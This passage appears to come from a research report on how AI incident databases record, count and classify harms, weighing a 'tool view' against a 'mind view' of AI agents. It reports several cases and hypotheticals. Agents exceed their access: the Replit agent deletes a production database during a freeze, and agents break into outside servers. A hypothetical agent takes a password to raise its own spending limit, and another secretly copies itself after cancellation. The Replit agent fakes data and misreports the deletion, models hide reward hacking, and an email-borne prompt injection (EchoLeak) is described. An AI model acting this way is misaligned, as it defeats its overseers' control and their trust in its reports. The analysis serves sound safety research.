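Mengesha and colleagues, some of whom also work on AIID or in the MIT group behind the tracker, describe six filters that an event must pass through to reach a public database. Two imaginary harms show how the filters work: a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, and a lender's AI program wrongly rejects reliable borrowers from certain postcodes.

Before an incident can be recorded, somebody has to detect the harm. An injured pedestrian knows at once, but a rejected borrower may never learn that the decision was wrong. Automated monitoring also misses some incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

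Someone must then attribute the harm to AI. Everyone can see the robot, but the borrower may blame a bank clerk or a missed payment. Next, someone must record the harm. A bystander's video or a hospital file preserves the collision, but the lender may never compare its rejections. The record must then reach someone willing to report it, and lending staff who spot the pattern have good reason to keep quiet.

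Capture depends on the database picking up the report, which is more likely if the report is in English and in the news. The last step is scope, which requires the event to fit the database's definition. AIR would exclude the borrowers' case regardless of the earlier steps, because it leaves out most programs that decide who is eligible for something. A general database would probably include it.

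The table applies invented pass rates to 1,000 cases of each harm. Each rate is the share of cases that pass a filter, out of those that passed all the earlier ones.

| Filter | Robot collisions: pass rate | Cases left | Wrongful loan refusals: pass rate | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 90% | 900 | 50% | 500 |
| Attribution to AI | 90% | 810 | 50% | 250 |
| Recording | 90% | 729 | 50% | 125 |
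| Disclosure | 70% | 510 | 20% | 25 |
| Capture | 80% | 408 | 40% | 10 |
| Scope | 100% | 408 | 90% | 9 |

The two harms are equally common, yet the database ends up with about 45 collisions for every loan refusal. No single filter increases the ratio of collisions to refusals by a factor of more than 3.5, but the effects multiply. A reader who corrected for only the most obvious bias would therefore still greatly overestimate how common collisions are relative to loan refusals.

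What an editor chooses to look for can also change a pass rate. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, says that after seeing reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election, he read the local press and then worked backwards through older coverage. He wanted to see what the record would look like if it included incidents that had received little attention abroad. At least 15 of the 148 incidents AIID added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo. Kosovo accounts for 14 of the 25 that Atherton labels political and civic influence operations.

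Atherton warns that his groupings do not measure how often harms occur. If those figures did, a country of under two million people would have suffered more than half the world's AI-driven political manipulation. His search still improved the database by preserving local cases that outsiders would have struggled to find. The previous roundup from the AI Incident Database (2026) contains a similar run of deepfake health adverts from the Balkans, and some of the Croatian ones date from 2023 and 2024.

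### What a rising count can mean

Three things determine how many incidents a database holds: how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how often a harm reaches the database. They multiply together:

recorded count = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × probability of being recorded

Suppose people give agents 100 million tasks in one year, 10 tasks in every million cause harm, and 5 per cent of the harms reach a database. There are then 1,000 harms and 50 records. The next year, people give agents 300 million tasks, 5 in every million cause harm, and 10 per cent of the harms reach the database. There are then 1,500 harms and 150 records. The number of records has tripled even though each task is half as likely to cause harm. It would also have tripled if each task had become three times as likely to cause harm and nothing else had changed. A reader who sees only the number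 of records each year cannot tell whether the tasks became safer or more dangerous.

Counts of recorded incidents can rise for reasons other than greater harm. The AI Incident Database (AIID) added 108 incident numbers between November 2025 and January 2026 and 148 between May and July, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). By mid-November, AIID's home page showed an Incident 1828, about 210 numbers beyond the end of the July batch. Part of the increase may reflect greater harm, but use of AI also grew over those months, and the editors were working through old reports.

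One way around this is to get exposure figures from another source. Regulators collect crash reports for driverless cars, and at least one operator publishes the miles its cars have driven, so a researcher can estimate crashes per mile. For conversations about self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues combined company figures and surveys, and estimated that harm per conversation fell from 2024 to 2025 even though total harm rose. They could not reach a conclusion about cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not report how many attempts they make. AIR has no figures for the number of agents in use or the tasks they perform.

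The OECD uses a different denominator, all AI news. It notes that AI incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a percentage of that news. This comparison usefully allows for the growth of AI journalism, but the amount of AI news is a poor measure of how much people use AI. For example, a wave of articles about share prices would lower the percentage without making any system safer.

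Comparing two periods can also help, since a bias that stays constant cancels out. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this, provided that the method of measurement stays fixed. That condition is hard to meet for agents. The OECD replaced its classification method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries to match. In the summer of 2026, journalists and investigators also began looking for agent break-ins that they would once have overlooked.

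Airlines and regulators know roughly how many flights take place. Even so, NASA warns that reports to its voluntary aviation reporting system cannot be used to estimate the total frequency of incidents or a stable trend, as Kumar and colleagues point out. Pilots and others choose whether to report, so the probability that an incident is recorded is unknown. AI incident databases usually lack both that probability and a measure of how much the AI systems are used.

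Public incident counts cannot test every prediction. The tool view predicts that accidents per use will fall as control improves, and checking this requires data on how much AI systems are used. Other predictions depend on the details of individual cases, such as whether a system continued after being told to stop. One well-documented case can establish that something has happened, and a set of distinct cases gives the minimum number of times it has happened, but neither shows how common it is.

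### Which view the gaps favour

The attention given to novel incidents probably inflates the evidence for the mind view. Mengesha and colleagues rate acute, dramatic and novel harms that clearly involve AI as the most likely to enter a database, and a machine that seems to turn on people fits that description. Under the headline *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, ITPro reported that the companies blamed much of the trouble on minor operational mistakes and on tasks that were too hard or impossible. A reader who sorted incidents by headline would count these as evidence for the mind view wrongly, or at least too soon.

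The OECD's monitor can even log a fear as a hazard. On 12 September 2026 it made two entries for the same public call by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI to slow AI development. The next day it added a warning from Amodei that AI could take control of the internet within a year. All three entries recorded only what people had said. Counting such entries as evidence for the mind view would let its supporters strengthen their case by repeating it. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) followed 14 themes and found that media attention moves from subject to subject, so a theme may fade from the record while the harm continues.

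Incident records tend to miss slow and diffuse harms. Most of these seem to be the kind the tool view predicts, such as those from an unfair scoring system, a careless benefits office or a recommendation program that nobody audits. Leaving them out makes break-ins by AI agents look like a larger share of AI harm than they are. Including them would change the proportions a good deal but might not much change which view the records support, since people who hold the mind view also expect organisations to use AI badly.

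Failed attacks rarely appear in incident databases either, so the databases miss some of the misuse that the tool view predicts, along with the defences that stopped it. If a bank's filter stops 999 fraudulent emails and lets one through, a database will record at most that one. Kumar and colleagues note that people also seldom report when controls on agents work. For 390 of AIR's 487 records, the sources don't describe how the controls performed. The tool view predicts that ordinary safeguards will prevent most repeats, so a record made up mostly of failures is biased against it.

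Reports from researchers who look for weaknesses add another distortion. Only 5 of AIR's 285 records from security disclosures or research demonstrations involve realised harm, compared with 179 of its 202 records from attacks or failures in the field. One security researcher's website is the first source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. Excluding those 75 raises the share involving realised harm from 24 to 31 per cent.

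The mixture of sources can even produce a pattern that looks like support for the mind view. Among those 336 records, the share with realised harm rises from 8 per cent for simple assistants to 54 per cent for fully autonomous systems. However, the records of assistants come mostly from researchers who tested a product and hurt nobody, while more than half the records of fully autonomous systems come from the field. When Kumar and colleagues gave each level of autonomy the same mix of sources, using the whole registry, the shares were 42 per cent for assistants and 45 per cent for fully autonomous systems, with lower shares for the levels in between. They caution that some groups are too small for a precise adjustment. The steep rise is therefore weak evidence that autonomy makes agents dangerous, though the adjusted figures do not prove that autonomy is harmless.

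Successful concealment leaves no record, so incident databases can miss evidence for the mind view. A database without concealed behaviour could mean that no system hides anything, or that the systems that hide things do it well. How strongly an empty result counts against the mind view depends on how likely reviewers were to catch concealment. Suppose the mind view predicts ten concealed actions in a set of logs, and reviewers have an independent 30 per cent chance of catching each one. The chance that they catch none is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3 per cent, so an empty result would be strong evidence against the prediction. If their chance of catching each action is only 1 per cent, they will miss all ten about 90 per cent of the time, and an empty result would be very weak evidence. Anyone who cites the absence of concealment should say who looked and how likely they were to find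 it.

### What laboratories choose to disclose

The best evidence about an agent is usually its transcript (the log of its reasoning and actions), which the company that ran the agent normally holds. Outsiders can see that somebody entered a server, but they generally need the transcript to find out whether the agent was finishing an assigned task or had some other aim.

Companies have reasons to keep such logs private, including lawsuits, regulators and worried customers. But they also have reasons to publish, since an outside victim may reveal the event anyway, and a laboratory that promotes itself as safety-focused can gain trust by disclosing incidents early. The published cases are therefore a selection, and it is hard for outsiders to tell how closely they represent all incidents.

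The disclosures of 2026 suggest that first accounts of incidents tend to be incomplete. After OpenAI described its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, six independent investigators told Reuters that the agents had also used ten other websites to leave messages for one another, according to ITPro. OpenAI replied that it was prioritizing cases with severe effects on third parties and was still examining lower-level abuse such as spam. Those priorities are sensible for a company that has to warn victims, but they mean that strange but harmless conduct, which may be an early sign of the kind the mind view predicts, is disclosed late or not at all. Anthropic also missed an incident when it searched its own transcripts, and found it later while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator.

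These omissions need not be deliberate. OpenAI told ITPro that the field has no clear standard for reporting misalignment in training, testing and use, and that it was developing a framework. Until companies share a standard, two laboratories with identical agents could disclose very different numbers of incidents, and the more open one would look worse.

Victims sometimes report incidents that the records would otherwise miss. The AI Incident Database's entry for Incident 1828 rests on a report by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Agents that a safety-testing firm was running in October 2026 had interacted with Epoch AI's website and staff. Epoch AI did not name the models or their developers because it had not independently verified which were involved. This was fair to the developers, but it means readers cannot use the case to check whether different companies' systems behave alike.

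### What reporting laws keep private

Governments have begun to require some incident reports, though the public will see few of them. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers a handful of companies that develop the most advanced models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

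Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of event that qualify: tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer. An agent that broke into a company's servers and hurt nobody would fall outside the loss-of-control clause. The deception clause requires no injury, and covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Reports of such deception would be among the official records most relevant to the mind view, but the law does not require anyone to publish them.

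New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027, too late to add to the record for 2020 to 2026. An earlier version applied to disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did a billion dollars of damage. The final version instead uses the definition in California's SB 53. Neither law requires public disclosure, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

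Under Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Reports on high-risk systems, such as those in critical infrastructure, go to national authorities under Article 73. The deadline is 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other cases. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers only harm that has occurred, so it excludes near misses. It also excludes many harms that Mengesha and colleagues think people would ordinarily call serious. Nobody has a mandate to combine the two sets of reports or publish them.

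Article 73 has probably produced few incident reports so far. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no jurisdiction outside the EU, California and New York that required reports specific to AI.

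Publishing companies' reports to regulators would help most with the cases on which the two views disagree, because investigators could compare a company's account with what it had told the regulator. It would also introduce a new bias. Kumar and colleagues note that a public database of data breaches carries a warning that legal requirements skew its sources, since organisations with a duty to report appear more often than others. If regulators published AI incident reports, the largest developers would fill the list, and a small firm whose agent caused the same kind of incident might never appear.

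## Deciding who or what caused an incident

After a researcher chooses a record, someone must assign a cause to each event in it, and the wording of the codes can determine the result of the comparison before anyone counts the events. If a scheme offers only "human" and "AI" as causes, a coder who reads that a driverless car misjudged a bend and hit a wall will probably choose "AI". Enough of these crashes will produce a large total under "AI" that looks like support for the mind view, even though Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected such crashes too. If the scheme offered only "developer" and "user", the same crashes would look like support for the tool view.

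AIID hosts several coding schemes, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Some schemes classify the harm an incident did, and others its cause. Among the causal schemes, MIT's covers the most incidents, while Kumar and colleagues designed AIR's specifically for agents.

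### The MIT causal taxonomy

MIT's taxonomy has three variables. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page defines them and gives totals for 988 incidents.

| Variable | What the coder decides | Number of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Which entity the source presents as the main cause | AI 699, human 281, other 8 |
| Intent | Whether the outcome was expected or unexpected "from pursuing a goal" | Unintentional 560, intentional 416, other 12 |
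| Timing | Whether the problem arose before or after end users had the system | After 958, before 22, other 8 |

The entity is "AI" when the risk comes from the system's own decisions or actions, such as generating harmful content. It is "human" when the risk comes from something people did, such as choosing poor training data, designing a system maliciously or using it improperly. These descriptions overlap when poor training data leads a system to make poor decisions, and a coder could then correctly choose either label.

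MIT's taxonomy descends from an earlier taxonomy of "pathways to dangerous AI" by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. MIT's researchers built their version to sort risks that other authors had described, not events that had happened, so the coder looks for the entity that a source "presents" as the cause. In a research paper, that is the author's considered opinion, but in an incident report it may be a journalist's first impression.

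The timing variable has a similar problem. MIT defines deployment as use by end users rather than only by developers. If a laboratory's agent broke into a stranger's server during a test, the incident would apparently be classed as pre-deployment, as would a coding error that nobody outside the laboratory noticed.

Intent is the hardest variable to use in this comparison, because MIT's definition does not specify whose goal the coder should consider. One of MIT's examples of an intentional risk is an AI that somebody programs to deceive, where the intention is the programmer's. *CSETv0*, an older scheme in the AI Incident Database from the Georgetown research centre CSET, is clearer. Under this scheme, an incident is "deliberate or expected" if the system acted roughly as at least one of the people responsible for it expected. CSET's annotators put 4 of 100 incidents in this category, classed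 72 as accidents and left 24 as unclear. The scheme had no code for the machine's own intention, so its results could not have supported the mind view.

CSET's annotators also recorded 45 "specification" failures, nearly half the sample, in which the system's behaviour did not match what its designer or operator truly intended. This category is broad enough to include a spam filter that blocks a customer's invoices because its designer described spam badly, so calling all 45 "misalignment" would overstate the evidence for the mind view.

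### What the 988 classifications can support

Of the incidents in the set, 699 (71 per cent) are coded "AI", but this total is not evidence that AI systems have goals of their own. For example, an AI Incident Database entry about Tesla is coded "AI", "unintentional", and "lack of capability or robustness". The tool view predicts failures like this, and so does the mind view for weak systems.

The incidents that might distinguish the views are those coded as both "AI" and "intentional". AIID gives the totals for entity and intent separately. Readers can filter the charts in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *incident overview* by both variables, but its written findings mention only that about half of all incidents are intentional. The separate totals show that between 127 and 416 incidents have both codes. Of the 988 incidents, 416 are intentional and 289 have a human or "other" as the entity,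 so even if all 289 were intentional, the remaining 127 intentional incidents would be coded as "AI".

MIT's other taxonomy, which sorts incidents by type of risk, shows that this is not much evidence for the mind view. Its subdomain 7.1 is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The seventh domain, safety failures and limitations, contains 261 incidents, of which 253 are in subdomain 7.3, lack of capability or robustness. If each incident has one code, at most 8 remain for subdomain 7.1 and three others, which cover dangerous capabilities, lack of transparency, and the welfare of AI systems. The assumption is reasonable because MIT required its models to choose a single category within each taxonomy when it tested them.

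At least 119 of the incidents coded "AI" and "intentional" must therefore fall outside subdomain 7.1. In many of them, a person probably had the goal and the system produced the harmful material. A coder could code a deepfake as "AI" because software generated the video, and "intentional" because a fraudster wanted it.

Even the remaining eight or fewer might not involve a system's own goals. The definition of 7.1 covers systems that act against the goals of their designers or users, including behaviour that people may introduce during development, "such as through reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation". Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system learns an aim that fits its training but differs from the intended one in other situations. An agent that cheated on an assigned test and an agent that copied itself to escape deletion could both be in 7.1, though the first was overreaching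 and the second had an objective nobody gave it.

The classifier can also miss cases that fit the definition. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, the Replit agent reportedly deleted the database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. It also reportedly produced fake data and wrongly claimed that the deletion was irreversible. The classifier assigned the same codes as for the Tesla incident: AI, unintentional and 7.3. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) emphasises that the agent ignored explicit instructions and took "unauthorized destructive actions". A coder with the same emphasis could reasonably have chosen 7.1, because the agent acted against its user's goals.

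The 988 incidents also leave out much of the agent record from 2025 and 2026. The tracker had grown to 1,600 incidents by the time of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, so at least 612 are missing from the totals above. Most of the 988 are probably old, since *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 962 incidents in the whole of AIID in March 2025. The database has since added cases such as Incident 1629, in which an Anthropic research model reportedly broke into a real company's application during an evaluation (AI Incident Database, *ai agent systems*). The low total for 7.1 therefore shows that own-goal cases were rare in AIID's early collection, when few agents were in use, but it is weak evidence about what agents did later.

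### AIR's four causal roles

Kumar and colleagues give every AIR record exactly one of four roles:

| Role | What it means | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | The system itself took the step that mattered | 380 | 124 (33%) |
| AI as target | Somebody attacked or exposed the AI system | 69 | 29 (42%) |
| Human acted on output | A person relied on what the system produced | 36 | 31 (86%) |
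| Elicitation only | Somebody only got the system to give a response | 2 | 0 |

These roles solve one of the problems with MIT's entity variable. If a lawyer files a brief containing court cases that a chatbot invented, MIT's coder must choose between the lawyer and the chatbot. AIR's coder can record that a person acted on the chatbot's output. If a thief steals data through a flaw in an AI product, AIR's coder does not record the product as having acted.

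But "agent acted" doesn't show whose goal the action served. Kumar and colleagues count a consequential request as agent action if the system makes it without a human choice in between, even if an attacker set it up. They cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers demonstrated in June 2025, as an example of an attack that needs no click. A crafted email could make the assistant send out private data, so the system would make the request but serve the attacker's goal. AIR records in a separate field whether an attacker triggered the event, so studying a system's own conduct requires combining the two fields.

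The role itself is often open to dispute. Kumar and colleagues mark 113 of the 487 records as debatable. Leaving those out hardly changes the share of agent-acted records with realised harm, which falls from 33 to 32 per cent. However, depending on how the debatable records were reassigned, the share could be as low as 27 per cent or as high as 42 per cent. By subtraction, about 65 of the debatable records are currently under "agent acted" and 48 are under the other roles, which contain only 107 records between them. Nearly half of the cases in which AIR lists something other than the agent's action as the main factor could therefore be arguable.

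### How far coders agree

The range of 27 to 42 per cent covers only the doubts that AIR's own curator noticed. One person assigned or decided all the original labels. A second person then checked every record but could see those labels. Kumar and colleagues report no figure for agreement between coders because the second person might have chosen differently without seeing the labels.

The two experts in MIT's June 2026 pilot worked independently and agreed more closely on each incident's risk level under the EU's AI Act (0.56) than on its severity (0.31). Four of the pilot's eight language models initially did worse than chance on the risk level, but the best model matched the experts after MIT rewrote its instructions.

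The causal codes were the easiest task for the models. MIT measured agreement on these codes as the percentage of exact matches. Every model matched the experts' final, agreed labels clearly more often than the two experts had initially matched each other.

This is encouraging for counting driverless car crashes, but much less so for comparing the two views. MIT chose the pilot's ten incidents so that every domain had at least one. Only two came from the domain that includes 7.1, so the pilot provides almost no evidence on whether models and experts agree about when an AI is pursuing its own goals. The experts also worked only from the reports in AIID. Richards and colleagues note that media reports generally lack the technical detail needed to establish the cause of an incident, so two coders can agree about what a newspaper reported and both be wrong about the cause. AIID has invited developers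 and deployers to give their own accounts since 2023, but only 5.8 per cent of new incidents had such a response when Richards and colleagues checked.

The tracker may add a further bias in how it handles those reports. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that sent each incident to a language model twice, first for the summary and causal codes, then for severity. The severity request left out commentary from the original reports because such commentary had contributed to mistakes. The request for causal codes still included it, so a headline about an AI that "goes rogue" could have influenced those codes. This evidently didn't happen in the Replit case, since several headlines used that phrase and the model still coded the incident as "unintentional".

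Larger tests of other coding schemes have had worse results than MIT's. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the ten main security risks in applications that use language models. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), a reviewer sorted 1,200 incidents into the list's categories. The reviewer's blind labels differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time, and the final labels overrode the models on 553 incidents. The paper attributes the disagreement to ambiguous categories rather than a faulty process. The only reviewer was also the paper's author, so the results cannot show whether a second person would have agreed with the reviewer or with the models.

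Coders can also produce similar totals while disagreeing about individual cases. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) examined the labels that raters use to explain failures in language models' reasoning. Independent raters did not reproduce one inspector's choice of which failures showed a "collapse", although the overall rates partly matched. Model judges also seemed at first to assign a cause 1.81 times as often as they should have. That factor fell to 1.17 without one round of two problems, whose translations were missing a clause. A missing sentence in a news report could mislead a coder in the same way. If a reporter leaves out that a manager told an agent to ignore its budget, it will look as if the agent defied its instructions, when in fact the manager made an ordinary mistake.

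Errors in assigning cause matter more for testing the two views than for telling a government which harms are common. Across a thousand frauds, errors in opposite directions can cancel out, but subdomain 7.1 has at most eight possible cases, so reclassifying three would change the result a great deal.

### Root causes and the regress

Investigators in aviation and medicine usually look for a chain of causes rather than a single one. The chain may run from a company's habits, through poor supervision, to one person's slip. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts this method and sorts the causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

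System factors are choices that developers make before a task begins. They include the training data and methods, the standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects a model to its tools. Contextual factors are specific to the task, such as an unclear request, more access than the task needs, or a web page with false information. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent notices information, understands it, decides what to do, or carries out the decision. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" for convenience and do not assume that agents think as people do.

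In the EchoLeak case, the system factor was that Copilot's scaffolding failed to filter out malicious text. The contextual factor was an attacker's email in an inbox that Copilot could read. The cognitive error may have been that Copilot failed to tell the attacker's commands from its user's, or that it recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. To decide which, investigators would need its activity logs, its reasoning traces and the design of Microsoft's defences, but, as Ezell and colleagues point out, a model's written reasoning does not always reflect the process that produced its action.

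This method works well for preventing repeat incidents, because investigators can look for a repair at each link in the chain of causes. It does not test the mind view, because it treats cognitive errors as results of system and contextual factors. For example, Ezell and colleagues classify an agent's attempt to manipulate a shopper, instead of finding what the shopper needs, as a cognitive error. An investigator would then look for the flaw in training or the unclear instruction that caused it. Even if an agent did acquire a goal that nobody gave it, the analysis would still trace the incident to something people did.

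An investigator can always find a human cause by going back far enough, and better investigations find more such causes. Richards and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Macrae of the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Macrae drew on official reports and identified 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. Someone classifying the crash from a short news story might have blamed only the car's software.

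People who hold the mind view can fairly object that tracing every incident back to earlier human causes would clear any machine of blame. An employee's fraud also has earlier causes, such as a careless recruiter and a weak audit, but nobody concludes that the recruiter committed the fraud. Looking only at the last step before the harm is just as unfair to the tool view, because the machine takes that step in almost every agent incident and would usually be blamed.

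A human cause should count in favour of the tool view only if it meets three conditions. It must be a particular choice, for example about access, testing, instructions or oversight. The person must have had a better option that was reasonable given what people knew at the time. That option must also have left the system able to do its job, which rules out removing all of an agent's access. The decision to build or release the system usually fails these conditions, and it cannot help anyone choose between the two views because both assume that someone made it.

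### One mishap under both schemes

Suppose a food wholesaler asks an agent to keep its warehouse stocked and forbids it to spend more than £20,000 a month without the manager's approval. The agent finds a finance officer's password in a shared folder, raises its own spending limit and orders £60,000 of fresh fruit. The agent stops when the manager cancels the job, but much of the fruit rots.

MIT's taxonomy allows several answers. The entity is probably "AI", though a coder who thinks the shared password was the main problem could choose "human". A coder who judges intent by the agent's goal of full shelves would choose "intentional", because the agent raised the limit on purpose to meet that goal, while one who goes by the wholesaler's expectations would choose "unintentional". The subdomain could be 7.1, because the agent acted against its user's wishes, or 7.3, because it could not reliably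 follow an instruction.

AIR leaves less room for disagreement. The agent acted, no attacker was involved, and a real party suffered harm. The agent counts as semi-autonomous, by analogy with Replit's, because it took several important steps without approval for each, but within a job somebody had given it. These labels describe the event well, but none shows whose goal the order served. The table presents slightly different versions of the story to show how much that matters.

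| What happens | Likely MIT codes | AIR role | Whose goal the harmful step serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the password to overspend on fruit | AI; either intent | Agent acted | The wholesaler's |
| A supplier hides a command in a price list, and the agent obeys it by over-ordering | Human or AI; intentional | Agent acted | The supplier's |
| The agent confuses boxes with crates, and the manager places the order it recommends | AI; unintentional | Human acted on output | The wholesaler's |
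| The manager cancels the job, and the agent secretly keeps buying computer storage for copies of itself | AI; intentional | Agent acted | Nobody's |

The harm comes from the system's own goals only in the last version, but that version has the same AIR role as the overspending and hidden-command versions. A coder could also give it the same MIT codes for entity and intent as either of them.

### Four questions for classifying an incident

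An incident's category becomes much clearer when an investigator answers four questions, using the fullest account available:

1. What did people ask the system to do?
2. What had they forbidden, and did the system receive that instruction?
3. What did the system do, including after anyone told it to stop?
4. What would have prevented the harm while leaving the system useful?

The answer to the first question shows whether an incident is misuse. An incident is misuse if a person wanted the harm and asked for it, even if the agent did nearly all the work. That person doesn't have to own the system, so the supplier who hides a command in a price list is misusing the wholesaler's agent.

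If nobody wanted the harm, the second answer helps to separate an accident from overreach. An agent that misreads an order form has had an accident, whereas one that raises its own spending limit to finish its task has overreached. Prohibitions too obvious to state, such as the one against using another person's password, should count too. But investigators should note whether a prohibition was explicit, because the case for overreach is weaker when the agent had to infer the rule. It is weaker still if the instruction never reached the agent.

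The third answer shows whether the behaviour served the task and ended with it, so it can reveal harm from the system's own goals. The system's actions are better evidence of this than its explanations. A chatbot's apology for having "panicked" may sound plausible but have little to do with why it acted. Reasoning traces are more useful, but developers can make them less reliable. Ezell and colleagues cite research by Baker and others in which penalising models for reasoning about reward hacking led the models to hide the behaviour.

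The fourth answer tests the tool view's prediction that ordinary safeguards work. It should not change the incident's category. If a spending limit at the bank would have stopped the agent from buying storage for its copies, the tool view would have been right about the safeguard, but the harm would still have begun with the agent's own goal. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* uses a related scale, sorting agents' overreach and deception into tiers by how much oversight would have caught or stopped them, from routine security up to an active human investigation. An incident that only such an investigation could have stopped counts more against the tool view than one that a password rule would have prevented.

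A single incident may need more than one classification. The Replit agent deleted the database and then gave false reports, and these two steps may have different causes. Investigators should classify each step before they label the whole event. Otherwise, they may treat an ordinary mistake as a rebellion because of one strange detail, or miss that detail because the mistake was ordinary.

Many public accounts will not contain enough information to answer all four questions, usually because nobody outside the company has seen the instructions or the logs. These cases should stay "unclear", as about a quarter of CSET's sample did, rather than be assigned to whichever view the coder finds more natural. Anyone counting the results can then assign the unclear cases first to one view and then to the other, as Kumar and colleagues did with their debatable records, to check whether the conclusion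 depends on the coder's guesses.

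## Counting misuse and malfunction in the general databases

Before 2023, self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the AI systems that appeared most often in AIID. Booth (2026) reports in the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that incidents involving deepfake video, in which software imitates a real person's face or voice, have outnumbered all three combined since then. The general databases therefore now consist largely of cases in which people used AI to deceive others, with a smaller number of malfunctions.

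### From facial recognition to deepfakes

Wrongful arrests are typical of the earlier pattern. Police in Maryland reportedly relied on a facial-recognition lead when they wrongly arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, and police in Florida reportedly made the same kind of mistake with Robert Dillon in August 2024. Both cases appear in Atherton's roundup of the incidents that AIID added between May and July 2026, so the Maryland case was added about five years after the arrest.

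Biased scoring, as in the Dutch benefits scandal, was another early concern. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* shows that, within its category for discrimination and toxic content, the share of incidents involving unfair discrimination has fallen since 2020 while the share involving toxic content has risen. Booth also found that reports of discrimination fell in 2025. People often never learn that a program scored them badly, so these declines don't show that employers and lenders have become fairer.

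Driverless taxis have become prominent among the vehicle cases. Atherton's roundup lists eleven robotaxi incidents, including one in which a Waymo car reportedly drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept into a waterway. It lists only one crash involving driver assistance, where a person is supposed to stay in charge. That was a fatal Tesla crash at a home in Texas, and the driver reportedly said the feature was on.

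Deepfakes grew much faster than any of these. The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025) counted 190 deepfake incidents in AIID since 2014, which was 17.2 per cent of the total but almost a third of each year's incidents since the start of 2023. According to TechRound, the news site Cybernews later examined all 346 AIID entries for 2025 and found fake audio, video or images in 179. Cybernews may have used a broader definition, since its total for one year nearly equals The National's for more than a decade.

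TechRound also reports that 132 of the 346 incidents involved fraud, and that 107 of those frauds used deepfakes. In total, 204 incidents, or 59 per cent, involved a deepfake, fraud or both. Another 37 concerned violent or unsafe content, including some of the chatbot cases discussed in a later section.

### Yearly totals and why they differ

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index, reports 362 AIID incidents for 2025 and 233 for 2024. The annual total stayed below 100 until 2022. The table lists these figures alongside counts that other people took from the same database at other times.

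| Year of incident | Earlier count | AI Index count |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | – | Fewer than 100 each year |
| 2022 | 91, in June 2023 | – |
| 2023 | 123, in January 2024 | 149 |
| 2024 | – | 233 |
| 2025 | 346, by Cybernews | 362 |
| 2026 | Year incomplete | – |

The counts for June 2023 and January 2024 come from Surfshark, a company that sells privacy software. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) gives the AI Index figure for 2023, which is consistent with the 56.4 per cent rise that Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) reports for 2024.

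Most of the differences arise because AIID's editors keep adding old incidents. Of the 148 incidents in Atherton's May to July roundup, 91 are dated 2026, 41 are dated 2025, 12 are older and four have no date. If the AI Index's total of 362 for 2025 included none of those 41, the total would now be about 403. The gap between the Index's 362 and Cybernews's 346 is small by comparison.

Recent trends can be misleading because some incidents are added to the databases late. In January 2024, Surfshark counted 87 incidents in the first half of 2023 and 36 in the second, and suggested that companies were starting to prevent them. The total for 2023 later grew by 26. Even if all 26 belonged to the second half, its count would be only 62, so the dip may have been real. But the total for 2024 was far higher, so companies probably did not have the problem under control.

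The year an incident counts towards also depends on how it is dated. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, uses the date the harm began if the records include it, and otherwise the database's date for the incident. A romance fraud that began in 2024 and came to light in 2026 could count towards either year.

The totals are also a poor measure of harm, because one entry can cover a great deal of harm. After an update to xAI's Grok chatbot in late December 2025, users made sexualised images of real women and children with it. Booth cites an estimate of 6,700 sexualised images an hour, more than three times the number of incident numbers in AIID.

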